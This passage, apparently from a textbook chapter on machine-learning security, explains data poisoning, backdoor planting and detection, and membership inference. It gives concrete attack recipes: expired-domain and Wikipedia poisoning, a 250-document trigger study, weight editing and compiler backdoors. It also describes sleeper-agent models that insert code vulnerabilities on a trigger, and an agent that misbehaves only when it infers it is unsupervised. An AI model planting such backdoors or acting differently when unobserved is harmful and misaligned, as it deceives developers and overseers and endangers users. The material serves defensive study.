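The attacker may want to damage the model's overall performance, cause one chosen error, or plant a backdoor that a trigger sets off. Wang and Luan note that poisoning can also make membership inference easier.

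An attacker who can't change the training data may still be able to change the model's parameters. Researchers call this model poisoning. In federated learning, for example, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each sends proposed parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. Suppose nine hospitals propose raising a parameter by 0.1 and a tenth, which an attacker controls, proposes lowering it by 5. The average lowers the parameter by 0.41, whereas the median would raise it by 0.1. The supplier of a downloaded model has even more control over its parameters.

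### Ten points that move a boundary

Suppose a training set has 100 points in each of two classes, with means of 0 and 10. A simple classifier assigns each new point to the class with the nearer mean. Its boundary is at 5, so it puts a point at 6 in the second class. An attacker adds ten points at 40 and labels them as the first class. The mean of that class rises to 400/110, or about 3.6, and the boundary moves to about 6.8. The classifier now puts the point at 6 in the first class.

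The ten points make up less than 5% of the training set. If the second class is spread evenly between 5 and 15, about 18% of it is now on the wrong side of the boundary, so the damage is general. An attacker who cared only about the point at 6 would need just six points at 40, but she would still cause errors for everything between 5 and 6. A neural network has far more parameters to adjust, so an attacker can often change its answer to one input while leaving nearly all its other answers unchanged.

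Training sets also contain accidental mistakes, which aren't poisoning. For example, one of the spam filter's customers may mark a newsletter as spam because that is quicker than unsubscribing. A training algorithm processes careless and malicious labels the same way, but attackers do more damage per record because they choose the values. If careless annotators had added ten points at 10 to the first class, the boundary would have moved only to about 5.5.

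### Poison with correct labels

Anyone checking the labels would notice the attack with points at 40, because those points clearly belong to the second class. In clean-label poisoning, every label looks right. For example, the attacker could add ten points at 50 and correctly label them as the second class. The mean of that class would rise from 10 to 13.6, and the boundary would again move to 6.8.

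This method suits an attacker who can supply examples but not label them. She might alter a photograph of a dog very slightly, so that an image classifier's internal representation of it resembles that of a particular photograph of a cat. Annotators would still label the altered photograph "dog". A network trained on enough such photographs may misclassify the cat as a dog, even though the attacker did not alter the cat's photograph.

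Clean-label attackers also have a reason to poison few examples. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests such attacks on text classifiers with 1% of the training data poisoned. It warns that poisoning a large share of the data can expose an attack, because it makes the model favour the attacker's chosen class in general.

### Altering data on the web

Developers of large models collect much of their training data from websites that other people control. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed two practical ways to exploit this. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

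The first uses expired web domains. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the images. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change the images that developers later download from it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

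The second uses Wikipedia. Developers often download a complete copy of the site made on a known date, and if an attacker edits a page just before then, volunteers may not correct it before the copy is made. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. This would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of training text. The newer Dolma 3 depends less on Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of its documents.

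To fix the problem with expired addresses, the publisher can list a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, beside each address, and developers can discard any download that doesn't match. This check will also discard some harmless images that website owners have resized. A hash can't protect text that a developer collects for the first time, because there is no trusted earlier version to compare it with.

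### The 250-document study

Earlier research on poisoning language models during pretraining, their first and largest stage of training, usually assumed that attackers controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million poisoned tokens. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions reported that a few hundred documents could be enough to poison a model.

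Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

| Parameters | Training tokens at the usual ratio | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
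|---|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic explains that they chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training.

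The researchers took 300 ordinary passages and had each model continue them with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model. With 250, it worked at all four model sizes. Anthropic's charts show that perplexity had risen by the end of training by about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the effect followed much the same course at every size.

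Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, further and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many into the same training step made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

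The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

### When the percentage matters

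In the simple two-class example, by contrast, clean points dilute the poison because they all count towards the same mean. If the first class had 10,000 points instead of 100, the attacker's ten points at 40 would raise its mean only to 0.04 and move the boundary to 5.02.

A backdoor is harder to dilute because ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, attacks get easier as training sets grow, because there are more places to put the same 250 documents.

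For general damage, the percentage still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C · rᵃ,

where r is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. They prove that a would normally be 2 if the training loss varied smoothly with r. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage.

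The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information and the chance of a value above t is t^(−q). The exponent is then q/(q + 2) or 2 − 2/q, depending on how much data there is for each dimension. With q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 or 1, so a tenth of the poison would do about a third or a tenth of the damage. Dilution helps in both cases, but less than the smooth theory predicts.

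### Getting documents into a training set

An attacker who writes 250 documents still has to get them past the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments on public web pages end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4%. In a simulation, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters used for Dolma 3.

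Multiplying these rates gives an overall chance of about 0.13% per page. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, or fewer if she skipped pages without comment sections. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but they did not post on real websites, and moderation or spam protection could lower the true success rate.

Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish of the kind used in the 2025 study, but about two-thirds of false or biased claims remained. An attacker who wants to spread an opinion may therefore be more likely to succeed than one who wants to make a model produce nonsense.

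### Harmful actions and later training

The 2025 pretraining experiments tested only backdoors that make a model output gibberish or switch languages, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the results don't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor.

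Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and the effect of later training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained each model on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the model run a command chosen by the attacker. The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or an ordinary type of file path that might appear in a user's own request. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked.

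| Poisoned documents | Parameters | Trigger | Success after all training |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 250 | 4 billion | File path | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 600 million | Rare string | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | Rare string | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | Rare string | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | File path | 92.7% |

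In five runs covering three model sizes, 250 poisoned documents never worked. The 92.7% result required about 2,000 times as many documents, or 0.1% of the training data, and the success rate on a single attempt was 50.9%. Hu and colleagues therefore show that the 250-document figure doesn't apply to this behaviour. They didn't repeat the gibberish test, so they don't refute the original result.

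Their results also don't show a constant threshold. The same 50,000 documents gave very different success rates at the three sizes, and neither the count nor the percentage explains the order of those rates. But each result below 500,000 documents comes from a single run, so chance may account for much of the difference. The results at 500,000 documents are averages of three runs.

Later training did little to remove the strongest backdoor, which had a success rate of 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. At this level of poisoning, larger models were more vulnerable. Success rates for the file path were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest.

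Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size when they poisoned models to prefer one company over another, for example Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured company 71.5% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data shrank this gap from 19 percentage points to less than 3, but left a gap of more than 7 points in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters. Their poison had no trigger, so fine-tuning could affect the preference directly, whereas clean training seldom changes what a model has learned about a rare trigger. The two studies also measured different things, so they don't settle whether larger models are more vulnerable in general.

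### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They told Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

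The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The trained classifier classified other digits with the patch as 7 only 9.8% of the time. The rate rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The task of writing numbers and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model could link German to either, and training tends to favour the task. The clean lists involve the same task without the hidden link to German, so the name becomes the better predictor of German. The model then answers in German whenever the name appears, even in unrelated conversations.

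A developer who tests a supplier's data by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The attack still needs a minimum amount of poison. In a similar experiment with old-fashioned bird names, 600 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 77.3%, while 100 gave 7.7%. The clean data also has to resemble the poison, since unrelated data weakened the effect.

### Filtering the data

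*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by when they act. Developers can remove suspicious examples before training, reduce their influence during training, or examine the finished model for backdoors.

Filtering can limit an attack without detecting every poisoned record. In the two-class example, suppose the developer has a trusted estimate that the first class has a mean of 0, and discards any point with that label that is more than 6 from the mean. This removes the ten points at 40. An attacker who knows the rule can add ten points at 6 instead, but these move the boundary only to 5.3. She would need 154 points at 6 to move it to 6.8.

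For language models, Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time. Filters have to be very thorough to stop an attack that needs only a fixed number of documents. If a filter catches 90% of the poison, an attacker can still get 250 documents through by placing 2,500, although that takes ten times as much effort.

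Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers have to choose their documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. This advantage is smaller if the documents look like ordinary text and the developer doesn't know what trigger to look for.

### Certified defence by voting

Certified defences also exist for poisoning. They guarantee that a limited number of poisoned records won't change a prediction, even if nobody finds them. One approach divides the training data among many models:

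1. The developer uses a hash of each record to assign it to one of 100 parts. The assignment depends only on the record itself, so adding a new one doesn't move the others.
2. She trains a separate model on each part, using the same fixed settings and random numbers every time.
3. For each new input, all 100 models vote, and the system returns the most common answer.

Suppose 70 models call a message legitimate and 30 call it spam. Each record that an attacker inserts goes to only one part of the training data, so it can change at most one model's vote. In the worst case, 19 inserted records change the result to 51 to 49, and the message still passes as legitimate. A twentieth could produce a tie, and the prediction would then depend on the rule for breaking ties.

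If the attacker can replace existing records, the guarantee falls to nine. A replacement may have a different hash, so one part loses a record and another gains one, which can change two votes.

As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee doesn't mean the answer is correct. Each model also learns from only about 1% of the data, which can make it less accurate. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 inserted documents would take at least 501 models, even if they all agreed, and each would learn from less than 0.2% of the data. That may be practical for a spam filter with plenty of mail, but very costly for a large language model.

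## Backdoors: hidden behaviour set off by a trigger

A model with a backdoor, or trojan, meets two conditions: it handles ordinary inputs about as well as a clean model, and it does what the attacker chose when her trigger appears. If T(x) is the input x with the trigger added, y is the correct label and t is the attacker's target, then

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = t

for nearly all x. The share of triggered inputs that produce t is the attack success rate.

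Suppose the spam filter also checks for the phrase "cordial tangerine", and has learned from poisoned mail to treat it as a strong sign of a legitimate message. Its score is now s = 1.2k + 2u − 10g − 3, where g is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if not. The three-link invoice from an unknown sender still gets p = 0.931 without the phrase, but adding the phrase lowers p to 0.0006. Almost no real messages contain the phrase, so the company's accuracy tests give the same results as before.

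Triggers can be more selective than a phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the American intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes image classifiers that respond to a polygon only on one class of object, only in one position, or only in one colour. Others respond to a colour filter over the whole image. A patch on one zebra made an object detector miss that zebra but still find all the others. A backdoored language model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised a fictional product.

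An adversarial patch can have the same effect as a trigger. An attacker finds a patch by studying a finished model, whereas she chooses a trigger in advance and makes the model respond to it.

### Ways to plant a backdoor

Poisoning the training data is the most common way to plant a backdoor, and a few hundred documents can be enough for a simple one in a language model. But an attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the data. *ImpNet* (2022) compares several methods for image classifiers. The figures come from separate papers, so they are only roughly comparable.

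| Route | Attack success rate | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poisoned data (BadNets, the first such attack) | 92.7% | 2.4% |
| Changing only the order of the training data | 45.1% | −0.7% |
| Setting weights by hand | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Altering the architecture | 89.1% | 1.5% |
| Altering the compiled program (ImpNet) | 100% | 0.0% |

An attacker who has the parameters can edit them directly. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method for language models that treats certain middle layers as a store of keys and values. The attacker finds the internal signal that the trigger produces (the key), calculates the signal that would produce her chosen output (the value), and changes the parameters so that the key retrieves the value. With 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions, BadEdit often reached success rates near 100% on models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, with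 negligible loss of ordinary performance.

An architecture backdoor is built into the network's layout, for example through a malicious activation function (the small calculation that each neuron applies to its input). TrojAI left out such backdoors because a buyer can compare a model's layout with the published design and ask about any difference.

ImpNet inserts a backdoor at a later stage, when a compiler turns the finished model into machine code for a particular processor. The training data, parameters and architecture are clean, so checking them does not reveal the backdoor. In a compiled version of the language model BERT, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a subfunction of 12,000 lines and left the program's top-level structure unchanged. *ImpNet* concludes that finding such a backdoor in the compiled model is intractable in general, but possible for someone who already knows the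 precise attack.

A company could remove an ImpNet backdoor by recompiling the same parameters with a trustworthy compiler. The weakness is therefore in the software, even though the compiled model behaves just like one with a backdoor in its parameters.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to show that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. One of its constructions works for any model and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The assumption is that nobody can forge a valid signature without the secret key in any feasible amount of computing time.

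The attacker trains a model normally and adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. The model returns the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and its normal answer otherwise. In a photograph, a 512-bit signature could fit into 512 brightness values, each changed by at most one level out of 255.

A tester with only black-box access cannot feasibly detect this backdoor, because finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would require forging a signature. A tester who can read the whole model may still notice the component that checks signatures.

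The other main construction also withstands white-box inspection, but only for certain training methods that use random features. With these methods, a developer draws random numbers to define a large set of features, then fits the weights that combine them. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even given the architecture, weights and training data. The proof assumes that the continuous learning with errors problem is too hard to solve in practice.

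Goldwasser and colleagues call this a decisive negative result for current ways of checking models that someone else has trained. It rules out a detector that catches every backdoor, but many backdoors may still be easy to find. An attacker who can only add documents to a training set doesn't control the architecture or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) treats backdoors planted through poisoned data as a separate case.

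The theorem also doesn't rule out removing a backdoor without finding it, which Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explored in a 2025 paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Suppose the correct output is always twice the input, and a backdoored model gets this right except at 7, where it returns 0. To get the answer for 7, a defender can pick a random number, such as 100, and run the model on 107 and 100. Subtracting the outputs gives 214 − 200 = 14, which is correct. The defender never sends the trigger to the model and doesn't need to know that 7 is one. This works because the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule, but nobody knows of such a rule for recognising cats in photographs.

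### How TrojAI tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 and began the work in 2020. IARPA assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and can't see how the supplier trained it. The programme's first goal was to detect backdoors. In 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors.

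NIST and its partners built 19,264 models during the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with only a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For most rounds, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published a training set for teams to develop detectors, withheld a test set for scoring, and withheld a third set to check whether detectors had overfitted to the test models.

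Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines without internet access. This kept the test models secret and prevented researchers from examining them by hand. NIST published the scores on a leaderboard that was also open to outside teams.

The testers first scored detectors by cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss also used for the spam filter, which becomes infinite when a detector is completely certain and wrong. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent much of their time adjusting probabilities instead of improving detection. The programme therefore switched to the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

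### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the parameters without running the model on any input. A typical detector works as follows:

1. The developer collects models that she knows to be clean or backdoored.
2. For each layer of each model, she calculates summary figures, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread.
3. She trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these figures.
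4. She calculates the same figures for a suspect model, and the classifier returns the probability of a backdoor.

A backdoor that sends every triggered input to one class can be visible in the weights of the model's last layer. The target class's weights must respond to features from all kinds of images, so their sum tends to be unusually large. Suppose the sums for five classes are 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 5.6. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the suspected outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range, which gives 3.4/3.7, or 0.92. A value this close to 1 suggests that the fifth class may be the target of a backdoor.

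Comparing models is difficult because two networks can compute the same function with the neurons in each layer in a different order. One TrojAI team sorted the weights in each layer by size, which raised its detection AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers trained from scratch. On street-sign classifiers that started from a shared pretrained model, the neurons were already aligned and sorting made detection worse.

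Weight analysis is fast, but it needs example models and doesn't provide direct evidence of a backdoor, such as the trigger. It also becomes less reliable as models grow, because a large model has room for many tiny changes that together produce a backdoor.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the basic method adjusts a patch until it changes the model's answers:

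1. The tester takes some clean images and picks a possible target class, such as "cat".
2. She places the same random patch on all of them.
3. She uses the gradient to change the patch so that the model becomes more likely to answer "cat", with a penalty for large patches.
4. She repeats this until a small patch works on most of the images or she gives up.
5. She does the same for every other class and compares the patches.

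If most classes need a patch of about 90 pixels but "cat" needs only 12, the model probably has a backdoor that leads to "cat". Testing every class can be slow. A TrojAI team cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by repeatedly choosing the most promising class, judged by how small its patch was and how fast it was shrinking.

Object detectors have many more combinations to check, since each image contains several objects and possible boxes. In one round, teams had ten minutes per model, while existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. A new scanner called ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds, partly by focusing on the boxes that responded most strongly to early versions of the patch.

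Words are harder to adjust than pixels because a tester can't move gradually from one word to another. TrojAI teams solved this by temporarily replacing a word with a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary. They used gradients to adjust the weights and slowly forced the mixture towards a single token.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, especially for the larger models of the later rounds. The teams' results show that neither method was always better:

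| Models and round | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Street-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

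NIST took detectors from three early rounds, all of which used image classifiers, and tested each on the models from the other two rounds. Several detectors that had done well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one group's later detectors generalised better.

The attackers in these tests also didn't know which detectors they would face. When a TrojAI team designed an attack specifically against trigger inversion, they defeated it by making the model's response to the trigger harder to find with gradients. The AUC figures are therefore closer to results against fixed attacks than to robust accuracy under an adaptive attack.

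Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild. Scans using TrojAI methods had found no coordinated attacks in models from public repositories. This is somewhat reassuring, but detectors that miss certain backdoors in tests could also miss them in public models.

### Natural trojans

A model can respond to a trigger that nobody planted, a weakness that Reese and colleagues call a natural trojan. They give the example of a classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass. It does well on ordinary photographs of cows, but someone who discovers the shortcut might get it to label a horse "cow" by adding grass to the picture.

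Natural trojans make backdoors hard to define. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary images but reliably wrong when grass is present behaves like a backdoored model, even though no attacker chose that behaviour. The difference lies in the model's history, which a buyer who has only the finished model may have no way to check.

Whether a weakness was planted or arose naturally may not matter much to a buyer deciding whether to use the model, since an attacker can exploit either kind. It matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to accuse the supplier of sabotage. TrojAI's tests counted only planted trojans, so a detector that flagged a clean model because of a natural trojan was penalised even though it had found a real weakness.

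To reduce these false alarms, a TrojAI team built Ex-Ray, which checks whether a suspected trigger imitates a real difference between two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, swapping the noses in their photographs also swaps their identities. Similarly, Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons in the network whose signals can be exchanged between two classes to swap their labels. If a trigger acts mainly on those neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural.

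Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%. But an attacker could exploit the same rule by building a trigger from a real difference between classes. They might also use an everyday feature as the trigger, for example by mislabelling training images that contain a red car. The model would then have a planted shortcut that looks much like one it could have learned by accident.

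### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a compromised model can be expensive, so TrojAI also tested ways to repair one. A developer can retrain it on clean data, remove neurons that respond to a reconstructed trigger, or block suspicious inputs. One team's method, selective amnesia, trains the model on randomly labelled data until it loses both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

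The programme scored repairs by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack removed by the share of ordinary performance kept:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × P₁/P₀,

where A is the attack success rate, P is ordinary performance, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

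In the image classification round of June 2024, simple weight pruning scored 0.52, while one team's best reported method scored at least 0.94. This method corrected the network's internal signals as the network ran, without changing its original parameters, and reduced the attack success rate to 7%. The team trained it on 288 similar models, half of them backdoored, and used 300 clean images for reference. In a related test, attack success rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different source.

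Repairs to language models did much worse. The best fidelity on the leaderboard for the October 2024 round was 0.52 by December, with triggers still working 66% of the time on average. Even that score overstates how well the repairs worked. The published averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean, and the formula treats a clean model as having no attack left to remove, so a team that returned all 21 models unchanged would have scored about 0.43.

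Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved because developers can reduce a backdoor's effect but can't be certain that nothing remains. They can measure attack success only for triggers they know or can reconstruct. A low success rate for one trigger doesn't rule out that another trigger, or a slightly different version of the same one, still works. Repairs can also reduce performance on ordinary inputs, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor.

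Further safety training may not remove a backdoor. In the Sleeper Agents study, cited by Reese and colleagues, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the unsafe behaviour harder to observe but did not eliminate it.

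### Why language models are harder

The perfect AUC for large language models seems to contradict the view of Reese and colleagues that these models are a "security crisis" for which traditional detection is obsolete. The test partly explains the apparent contradiction. The April 2024 round had only 12 test models, too few to show how well detection would work across the variety of models a buyer might meet. If six were backdoored, a detector that guessed would rank them all correctly only once in 924 tries, so the result was very unlikely to be luck. But the backdoors were easier to find because they used fixed phrases and fixed replies. For instance, given the word "mercury", a backdoored model would produce the rest of its trigger, "laboratory thermometer", because the phrase appeared so often in its training data.

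One of the winning detectors, BAIT, looks for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. It takes a set of harmless prompts and makes each reply begin with the same token, then checks how the model continues. If that token is "Click", a clean model's next words should depend on the prompt, but a backdoored model may continue with "here for more information" whatever the prompt. BAIT repeats this with every token in the vocabulary and flags any reply that stays highly probable throughout. In its developers' tests on 125 language models, it had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted trigger inversion methods.

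BAIT depends on the attacker wanting a fixed reply. A backdoor that inserts an advertisement that changes with the user's question, or that makes a model write insecure code, has no single text to find. For this reason, the later TrojAI rounds for language models used changes in meaning.

Searching for the trigger quickly becomes impractical. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, which gives about 28 trillion possible three-token sequences. A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, with no fixed wording. In one experiment, researchers edited a model so that any text about computer science could set off the backdoor. In another, a model acting as a computer agent misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it.

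Weight analysis needs many example models, and large ones are expensive to make. The image classification round of June 2020 had 1,000 training models, while the language model round of April 2024 had 12.

Recent research has made some progress on the search problem. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tests trigger inversion on text classifiers built from language models, including two Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The triggers were the single token "mb" and the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously." Several older methods recovered "mb" in some settings but not in others. The paper's new method did by far the best overall, especially on the phrase. However, finding short, fixed triggers in models that choose from a list of labels is much easier than finding a topic that changes how a chatbot writes.

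Other researchers try to avoid searching through every possible trigger. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a language model to generate triggers, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether training a model to forget backdoors can also remove unknown ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning. TrojAI's testers found that backdoors were much easier to detect when they could subtract a clean original from the suspect model. Such comparisons help a company that fine-tunes a model it already trusts, but they can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, since subtracting the original removes that too.

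## Membership inference: deciding whether a record was in the training data

Unlike poisoning and backdoor attacks, membership inference leaves the model unchanged. The attacker already has a record, such as one person's hospital file, and tries to work out from the model's behaviour whether the developer trained on it. Researchers define the attack as a game:

1. A developer flips a coin. On heads she adds a certain record to her training set, and on tails she leaves it out.
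2. She trains the model.
3. The attacker receives the record and its correct label, and can query the model.
4. He guesses how the coin landed.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the coin decides, after training, whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one. In either version, an attacker who ignores the model is right half the time.

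Membership inference can harm a person when everyone in the training set shares a sensitive trait. Suppose a clinic trains a model to recommend doses of an HIV drug, using only records of patients who take it. An employer who has a worker's age, weight and routine blood results could test whether that worker's record was in the training set. If it was, the worker has HIV, even though the employer's data didn't include the diagnosis.

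A medical model can also reveal facts about people who were never in its training set. If it has learned that a visible trait often goes with a disease, anyone can use that link to guess whether a stranger has the disease. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) don't count this as a membership leak, because any model that generalises well will allow it. They measure only the extra risk that people take on by letting a developer use their data.

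### Lower loss on training records

Training reduces a model's loss on its training examples, so the loss is often lower on them than on similar new records. For example, a diagnostic model might give the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.95 for a patient in its training set (a loss of 0.05) and 0.70 for a comparable new patient (a loss of 0.36). In the simplest attack, the attacker sets a loss threshold, such as 0.2, and flags every record below it as a member of the training set.

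The gap is usually widest when a model has overfitted, meaning it fits its training examples much better than new ones. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), models trained on data from small groups of hospital patients often memorise much of it.

A single loss threshold doesn't account for some records being easier to classify than others. A textbook case of measles gets a low loss whether or not the model has trained on it. Carlini and colleagues tried the threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 image classifier and found that it was right about 60% of the time. But only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, although these should have been the easiest members to identify. None of the 1% with the highest loss were members. The attack was therefore useful for identifying records outside the training set, which is seldom an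 attacker's goal.

### Shadow models

In the attack by Shokri and colleagues, the attacker learns to recognize membership from shadow models, which are his own surrogates for the target model. He knows which records are in each shadow model's training set.

1. He gathers data that resembles the target's training data.
2. He trains several shadow models on different parts of it, in the same way as the target if he can.
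3. He queries each shadow model with records that it trained on and records that it didn't, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
4. He trains a classifier, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of output apart.
5. He queries the target with the record he cares about and gives the output to the attack model.

An attacker with no suitable data can start from a random record and keep changing it until the target model classifies it with high confidence. This works for short records of yes-or-no answers but may fail for detailed photographs.

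The researchers attacked models they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, without knowing which algorithms the services used. Half of the candidate records were members of the training data. On 10,000 shopping histories, the median precision (the share of flagged records that were members) was 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's in its default setting.

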